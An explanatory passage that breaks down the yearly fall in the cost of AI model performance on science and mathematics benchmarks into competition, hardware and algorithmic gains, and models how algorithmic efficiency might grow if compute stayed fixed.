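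The cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific knowledge and reasoning, and 11.7-fold a year on competition mathematics. To separate the causes, Gundlach and colleagues looked at models whose weights anyone can download. Many companies can offer these, so competition should already keep their margins low. They then removed a 30% yearly fall in hardware prices and attributed the rest to better algorithms:

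| Yearly fall in price | Science questions | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |

If chip prices had stayed fixed, the cost of achieving a given score would still have fallen 3.7-fold a year on the science questions and 8.2-fold in mathematics. By this estimate, hardware accounts for about a fifth of the fall in cost for science and a seventh for mathematics, on a log scale.

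The exact rates are uncertain, and the 90% interval for the total on science questions runs from 2.4 to 11.5. When Gundlach and colleagues included all downloadable models, not just the best-value ones, the price of a given science score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than the fall in hardware prices. But other estimates of algorithmic progress agree with the threefold figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists Epoch AI's estimate that the computation needed to train a model of given ability halves every 8 months, or falls 2.8-fold a year, and a guess of about fourfold a year from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

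New abilities may not be affordable even as existing ones get cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because new models were larger and reasoned for longer. On the science questions, scores improved only about half as fast when cost was held fixed. A stall that held budgets constant would therefore slow progress in the most capable systems, while older abilities kept getting cheaper.

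Algorithmic progress would probably slow too. Some of it comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, and that depends on someone being able to afford the larger one. Experiments also need compute. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, if the compute for experiments stays constant, the efficiency of algorithms grows as:

efficiency after *t* years = (1 + β × initial growth rate × *t*)^(1/β)

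Here β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If algorithmic efficiency is initially improving threefold per year (a growth rate of ln 3, or 1.1), 20 years of constant compute would make algorithms 23 times more efficient with a β of 1, about 7 times with a β of 2, and about 140 times with a β of 0.5. Three years at the present pace would make them 27 times more efficient.

Forethought thinks software could eventually make AI training about 12 orders of magnitude more efficient, based on a rough comparison with how much computation a human brain uses to learn. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* argues that algorithms will run into limits, as chips do. The calculation for a 20-year stall relies on much smaller software gains than Forethought's figure. With frozen transistors and a β of 1, hardware ten times cheaper and algorithms 23 times more efficient would let the same budget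 do work that would cost about 230 times as much today.
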